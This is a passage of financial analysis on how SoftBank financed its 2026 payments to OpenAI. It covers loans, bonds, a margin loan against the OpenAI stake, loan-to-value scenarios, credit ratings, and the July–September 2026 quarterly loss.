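SoftBank drew $10 billion for the April payment and another $10 billion for the July payment. In April it also began to refinance, selling notes worth $1.5 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Issuance of Foreign Currency-Denominated Senior Notes* (2026), and 1.75 billion euros. Part of the proceeds went towards repaying the bridge loan, according to Newswav's *SoftBank raises $1.5 billion, 1.75 billion euros with bond sale*.

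Investors demanded higher interest rates than they had the previous summer. SoftBank paid 7.625% on dollar notes due in 2029, compared with 6.5% on the 2029 dollar notes it sold in July 2025. The rate on notes due in 2031 rose from 6.875% to 8.25%. Some of the increase may reflect market interest rates rather than doubts about SoftBank.

Most of the refinancing came in August and September 2026. Around 20 banks committed to a two-year loan of $11.87 billion, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). SoftBank also set a 4.75% interest rate on a seven-year bond of 1 trillion yen (about $6.5 billion), according to its *Determination of Terms and Conditions for the Issuance* (2026).

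SoftBank also sold foreign-currency notes. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, had reported that SoftBank was considering $10 billion to $20 billion of dollar and euro bonds. SoftBank made the final $10 billion payment to OpenAI on October 1 with money from notes it issued in September, according to 每日经济新闻's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese news report on SoftBank's November results. If the notes covered the whole payment, the sale raised at least $10 billion.

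By then SoftBank had repaid the bridge loan and cancelled the facility. It had drawn $30 billion in all, $10 billion more than the April and July payments required. It decided to repay the remaining $25.9 billion on September 15, six months early, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). This removed the March 2027 deadline, but SoftBank had largely replaced the loan with other debt. The new two-year loan falls due in 2028 and the yen bond in 2033.

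### Borrowing against the OpenAI shares

SoftBank borrowed against its OpenAI stake after four months of trying. It approached lenders in April 2026 for a $10 billion margin loan. According to The Next Web, the proposed terms were two years, with an option to extend for a third, at about 4.25 percentage points above the main US overnight rate, or roughly 7.88%.

SoftBank's talks to borrow against its OpenAI stake stalled because OpenAI is a private company and lenders found it hard to value, according to The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026). Lenders can't look up a daily share price for OpenAI or sell its shares quickly if SoftBank defaults, as they can with Arm. The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake* reports that SoftBank cut its target to $6 billion in May, then went back to seeking $10 billion in July.

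In July, SoftBank offered to add a corporate guarantee to the loan, as Stanciuc reported in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (2026). The guarantee would let lenders pursue SoftBank itself if the OpenAI shares turned out to be worth too little.

On August 5 SoftBank signed a two-year, $10 billion loan arranged by Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and Apollo, an American investment firm. The borrower must put up cash or repay early if, for example, the value of OpenAI's preferred shares falls sharply, according to 金融界. SoftBank and Vision Fund 2 can use the money for general corporate purposes.

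The loan is weak evidence for SoftBank's own valuation of OpenAI. SoftBank's stake had a book value of $79.6 billion in March, and it had since bought another $20 billion of shares, so the loan was only about a tenth of what SoftBank said the whole stake was worth. Even then, lenders insisted on being able to recover the money from SoftBank itself.

SoftBank soon sought about $10 billion more, which The Next Web also described as a loan against the OpenAI stake. The size and timing fit the $11.87 billion loan that SoftBank completed in September, but it is unclear whether OpenAI shares secure that loan.

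## What a fall in OpenAI's value would do to SoftBank

At the end of 2025, OpenAI made up about 22% of SoftBank's holdings. If the stake had become worthless, SoftBank's LTV would have risen from 20.6% to about 26%, slightly above its normal limit of 25%. The outcome would have been much worse if Arm's share price had fallen too. Arm is SoftBank's other large AI investment, and SoftBank has borrowed heavily against its Arm shares.

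### How much of SoftBank is OpenAI

SoftBank reports its OpenAI stake in dollars and its total holdings in yen. The table combines the two, using the yearly series in SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026), a briefing on April–June 2026. The OpenAI percentages are estimates and slightly too high, because they ignore Son's share of Vision Fund 2 and the fund's debts.

| End of | Holdings (trillion yen) | OpenAI (trillion yen) | OpenAI as % of holdings | OpenAI as % of NAV | Arm as % of holdings |
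|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 39.0 | 1.5 | 4% | 5% | 51% |
| September 2025 | 39.9 | 3.9 | 10% | 12% | 46% |
| December 2025 | 39.0 | 8.5 | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| March 2026 | 48.3 | 12.7 | 26% | 32% | 40% |
| June 2026 | 83.1 | 14.6 | 18% | 20% | 60% |

OpenAI made up about 1.5% of SoftBank's holdings in March 2025, when the two companies signed their agreement. In February 2026, BTIG, an American brokerage, estimated that OpenAI accounted for 30% of SoftBank's net asset value, close to the 28% calculated from SoftBank's December figures.

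OpenAI made up a smaller percentage of SoftBank's holdings after March 2026, but SoftBank had not cut its exposure. It put another $10 billion into OpenAI that quarter, while the value of its Arm shares rose from 19.1 trillion yen to 49.9 trillion. Together, OpenAI and Arm went from 55% of SoftBank's holdings in June 2025 to 78% a year later.

### Losses and LTV

A fall in OpenAI's value would first reduce SoftBank's profit. The stake was worth $99.6 billion at the end of September 2026, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on SoftBank's November results. A 10% fall would have cost SoftBank about $10 billion, or roughly 1.6 trillion yen, before tax. Son's vehicle would absorb some of the loss, but only until its interest in the fund was worth nothing.

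SoftBank could lose a lot of reported profit before it lost any of the money it invested. By October it had paid $64.6 billion for shares worth about $109.6 billion at the latest price. A 41% fall in that price would wipe out the gain and return OpenAI to its October 2025 valuation of around $500 billion.

The effect on LTV depends on OpenAI's share of the holdings. If that share is *s*, and OpenAI loses a fraction *d* of its value while SoftBank's debt stays the same, then:

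new LTV = old LTV ÷ (1 − *s* × *d*)

For December 2025, *s* was about 0.22. If OpenAI's value had halved, LTV would have been 20.6% ÷ 0.89, or 23.1%. If OpenAI had become worthless, LTV would have been 26.4%. BTIG's estimate implies a slightly larger *s* of 0.24, which gives LTVs of 23.4% and 27.1% in the same two cases.

The calculation for Arm is different because SoftBank subtracts its loan against the Arm shares from their value. In December the shares were worth about 15.8 trillion yen and the loan was about 3.1 trillion, so SoftBank counted 12.7 trillion. If the shares had halved in value, SoftBank would have lost 7.9 trillion yen, or 62% of the amount it counted.

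| LTV if… | December 2025 | June 2026 | After the October 2026 payment (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing falls | 21% | 13% | 19% |
| OpenAI halves | 23% | 14% | 22% |
| OpenAI becomes worthless | 26% | 16% | 25% |
| OpenAI and Arm both halve | 30% | 22% | 32% |
| OpenAI becomes worthless and Arm halves | 36% | 26% | 40% |

The last column starts from SoftBank's own estimate of its holdings at August 5 share prices and adds the $20 billion that SoftBank paid OpenAI in July and October, treating all of it as borrowed. SoftBank might report a lower starting figure, because it arranged the $10 billion loan against its OpenAI shares through Vision Fund 2, and it subtracts the fund's debts from the fund's value instead of including them in its own net debt.

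In the summer of 2026, SoftBank's Arm holding lost nearly as much value as its entire OpenAI stake was worth. Arm's share price fell from $354.57 on June 30 to $274.58 on August 5, which cut the value of the holding by 13.1 trillion yen. SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio (LTV) rose only from 13.0% to about 15.5%, but it had been unusually low before the drop because Arm's shares had just surged. A similar loss in December 2025 would have raised LTV to about 31%.

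SoftBank's August briefing also confirms that LTV leaves out loans backed by its shares in Arm, SoftBank Corp. and T-Mobile, as well as half of its hybrid debt. With this debt included, LTV would have been about 30% in December 2025, and 18.5% rather than 13.0% in June 2026.

A reasonable argument for excluding the share-backed loans is that lenders can claim only the pledged shares, not SoftBank's other assets. Asked about the hybrids on the February call, Goto said that rating agencies exclude half of them too (SoftBank Group, *Q3 FY2025 Global Conference Call Q&A*, 2026).

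### What happens at 25%

On the same call, a participant pointed out that SoftBank's commitments were bringing its LTV very close to 25% and asked what it would do when it got there. Goto replied that its financial policy had not changed and that the limits were internal policies, not covenants agreed with lenders. LTV might therefore go above 25% for a time, and SoftBank would have to explain how it planned to bring it back down. He listed paying down debt, selling assets and using non-recourse loans, where the lender can claim only the collateral, as possible ways to do so.

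So crossing 25% would not in itself oblige SoftBank to repay anyone. But Goto's remedies would be harder to use after a crash, because SoftBank would be selling assets at low prices and lenders would lend less against them.

Goto takes the risk of running out of cash seriously. In November 2025, a participant asked him which of SoftBank's two rules would come first in a downturn, the LTV limit or the requirement to hold enough cash for two years of bond redemptions. According to SoftBank Group's record, Goto called them equally important but said that a cash shortage could lead to default. SoftBank holds two years' worth because bond markets sometimes shut altogether.

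In June 2026 SoftBank had 2.3 trillion yen of cash and unused credit, and 1.5 trillion yen of bonds to redeem over the next two years. The rule covers bonds but not bank loans. SoftBank's two-year loans of $10 billion and $11.87 billion, both due in 2028, total about 3.5 trillion yen, which is more than the cash and unused credit it had in June.

### Margin calls and forced sales

A fall in OpenAI's value could trigger demands for cash under the $10 billion loan that SoftBank took out against its OpenAI shares. It would not directly affect the larger loans against Arm and SoftBank Corp., which depend on those companies' share prices.

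SoftBank says it sets such loans at about 20% to 40% of the collateral's initial value. In June 2026 the Arm loan equaled only 6% of the value of all SoftBank's Arm shares, down from about 20% in December, because the shares had risen so much.

In September SoftBank used some of that room to raise another $5 billion by increasing the Arm loan, according to 观点新媒体. If Arm's shares returned to their December 2025 price, a $25 billion loan would equal about a quarter of the value of SoftBank's whole Arm holding. SoftBank could probably cover a margin call at that level by pledging more shares, but it would then have fewer left to borrow against.

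SoftBank would also have few shares to sell apart from Arm. Listed companies made up 69% of SoftBank's holdings in June 2026, and Arm alone made up 60%. The other listed shares were worth about 7.5 trillion yen, less than SoftBank's net debt of 10.8 trillion yen. SoftBank had already sold its Nvidia shares and most of its T-Mobile shares to help pay for OpenAI. In a crisis, it would probably have to sell Arm shares or borrow against them. A large sale would push down Arm's share price, and Arm shares back SoftBank's biggest margin loan.

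SoftBank could instead issue new shares. Goto said on the February call that this was an option, but that equity generally costs more than debt and dilutes existing shareholders. Equity would cost even more after a fall in SoftBank's share price, when SoftBank would be most likely to need the money.

### Rating agencies and the cost of borrowing

Lenders can charge SoftBank higher interest long before it faces a margin call. Interest expense at the parent company and its financing subsidiaries had already roughly doubled in a year, to 265.8 billion yen in April–June 2026. SoftBank attributed the increase to more debt and higher rates.

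The rating agencies moved in different directions. In September 2025, after SoftBank's first payment to OpenAI, Moody's raised SoftBank's rating from Ba3 to Ba2, two steps below investment grade. SoftBank pointed out in its response, published among SoftBank Group's *Press Releases*, that it had not asked Moody's for a rating.

A participant on SoftBank's February 2026 call said rating agencies were warning that the company had little room left at its current rating. S&P rated SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade, with a negative outlook. It changed the outlook to stable on July 16, 2026, after a rise in Arm's value had cut SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio (LTV) to 13.0%. In August, the Japanese agency JCR still had a negative outlook on its A rating for SoftBank.

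In February, another participant recalled that S&P had downgraded SoftBank before Arm's listing, and asked how the agency would treat the wait for an OpenAI listing. Goto said the likelihood and timing of a listing were among the factors in assessing OpenAI's value. He added that SoftBank would keep explaining how the stake could strengthen its credit, but that the decision was up to the rating agencies.

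### The case against SoftBank, and Goto's defence

Critics think SoftBank has invested too much in one company that still loses money and faces strong competitors. OpenAI needs investors to keep funding it, and if they lose confidence, SoftBank can't simply sell its shares on a stock exchange. Selling even part of the stake could also set a lower price for the rest.

SoftBank's exposure to OpenAI goes beyond its shares. The two companies planned to split equally the equity funding for their joint projects in Stargate, a programme to build data centres in the United States. SoftBank also planned to pay OpenAI $3 billion a year for an AI service called Crystal intelligence. It was paying Arm about $200 million a quarter, largely to develop AI chips that SoftBank hopes to use in Stargate. If OpenAI ran into trouble, SoftBank might lose money on its stake and lose a partner and customer for its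 data centres at the same time. Some of Arm's prospects would suffer too.

Investors had mixed feelings about the February results. *SoftBank’s, OpenAI*, a market commentary, reports that SoftBank's shares rose 2.4% on February 12, before the results came out, and fell 8.9% the next day. It links the fall to worries about concentration, but puts the shares' discount to net asset value at 17%, narrower than the six-month average of 26%.

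In February a questioner noted that OpenAI had 800 million weekly users, short of a reported target of 1 billion. Goto replied that 800 million was already a very significant scale and that OpenAI's competitive position remained strong. Addressing high AI valuations in November, he had said that SoftBank cares more about a company's strategic importance, as long as SoftBank's own finances allow the investment. He has also argued that not investing would be the greater risk.

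That last argument may well justify owning a stake in OpenAI, but it doesn't justify a stake of 13% or borrowing so much to buy it.

His claim that SoftBank's gains come from several holdings had more support in April–June 2026 than it had in February. SoftBank recorded no gain on OpenAI that quarter but still made a net profit of 347.3 billion yen. It gained 1,332.9 billion yen on Intel, the American chipmaker, and 358.4 billion yen on ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. But Intel and Arm shares had both risen on expectations of demand for processors, and they fell over the summer.

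### The loss of July–September 2026

On November 10, 2026, SoftBank reported a net loss of 1.12 trillion yen for July–September, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years. Analysts had expected a profit of 129 billion yen, according to IANS's *SoftBank reports $7.1 billion quarterly loss as AI investment concerns weigh* (2026).

SoftBank did not write down its OpenAI stake in the September quarter. Its cumulative gain on the stake was $45.0 billion at the end of September, the same as in March and June. The stake's value rose by $10 billion over the quarter only because SoftBank made its July payment.

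About half of the loss came from data centres. SoftBank lost 597.2 billion yen (about $3.7 billion) after reviewing its plans for power equipment in the United States, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026). It had made non-refundable payments to reserve equipment and manufacturing capacity for a data-centre campus in Ohio, according to 金融界's *AI豪赌遭反噬！数据中心项目减记及科技股持仓走软拖累下 软银(SFTBY.US)Q2巨亏71亿美元* (2026). Reuters also attributed the loss mainly to data-centre spending and financing costs.

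Falling share prices also did some of the damage. Intel's shares fell from $139.63 at the end of June to about $101 by August 5, which cut the value of SoftBank's stake by around $3.4 billion. The Vision Funds segment lost 81.6 billion yen, when analysts had expected it to make 222 billion. The fall in Arm's share price reduced SoftBank's net asset value, not its profit, although news reports also listed Arm among the causes.

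The unchanged gain on OpenAI is only limited reassurance about the stake's worth, because SoftBank's valuation still matched the price set in February, although technology shares had fallen since. SoftBank can adjust a deal price when it sees a reason to. Its accounting chief, Kazuko Kimiwada, said in November 2025 that it had valued the stake slightly below the $500 billion price at the end of that September to allow for certain risks. In September 2026 it evidently made no adjustment large enough to change the $45.0 billion gain.

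By the time of the November results, SoftBank's shares had fallen more than 50% from their June record, before any write-down. IANS described the company as an indicator of how investors feel about OpenAI, whose own shares they can't trade on an exchange. But the fall also reflected Arm's decline, SoftBank's growing debt, and fears that a Democratic victory in the American midterm elections would stall Son's projects. On the day of the results, the shares rose nearly 14% before SoftBank reported (Kageyama, 2026, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*). Swings like these make it hard to tell how much of the fall was due to OpenAI.

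A stock-market listing would give the stake a public price and make it easier to sell or borrow against. OpenAI confidentially filed draft listing documents with the American securities regulator in June 2026, but has since postponed the listing to 2027. SoftBank's two large loans fall due in 2028, so if OpenAI delayed for another year or more, SoftBank might have to refinance them while its second-largest holding was still unlisted.
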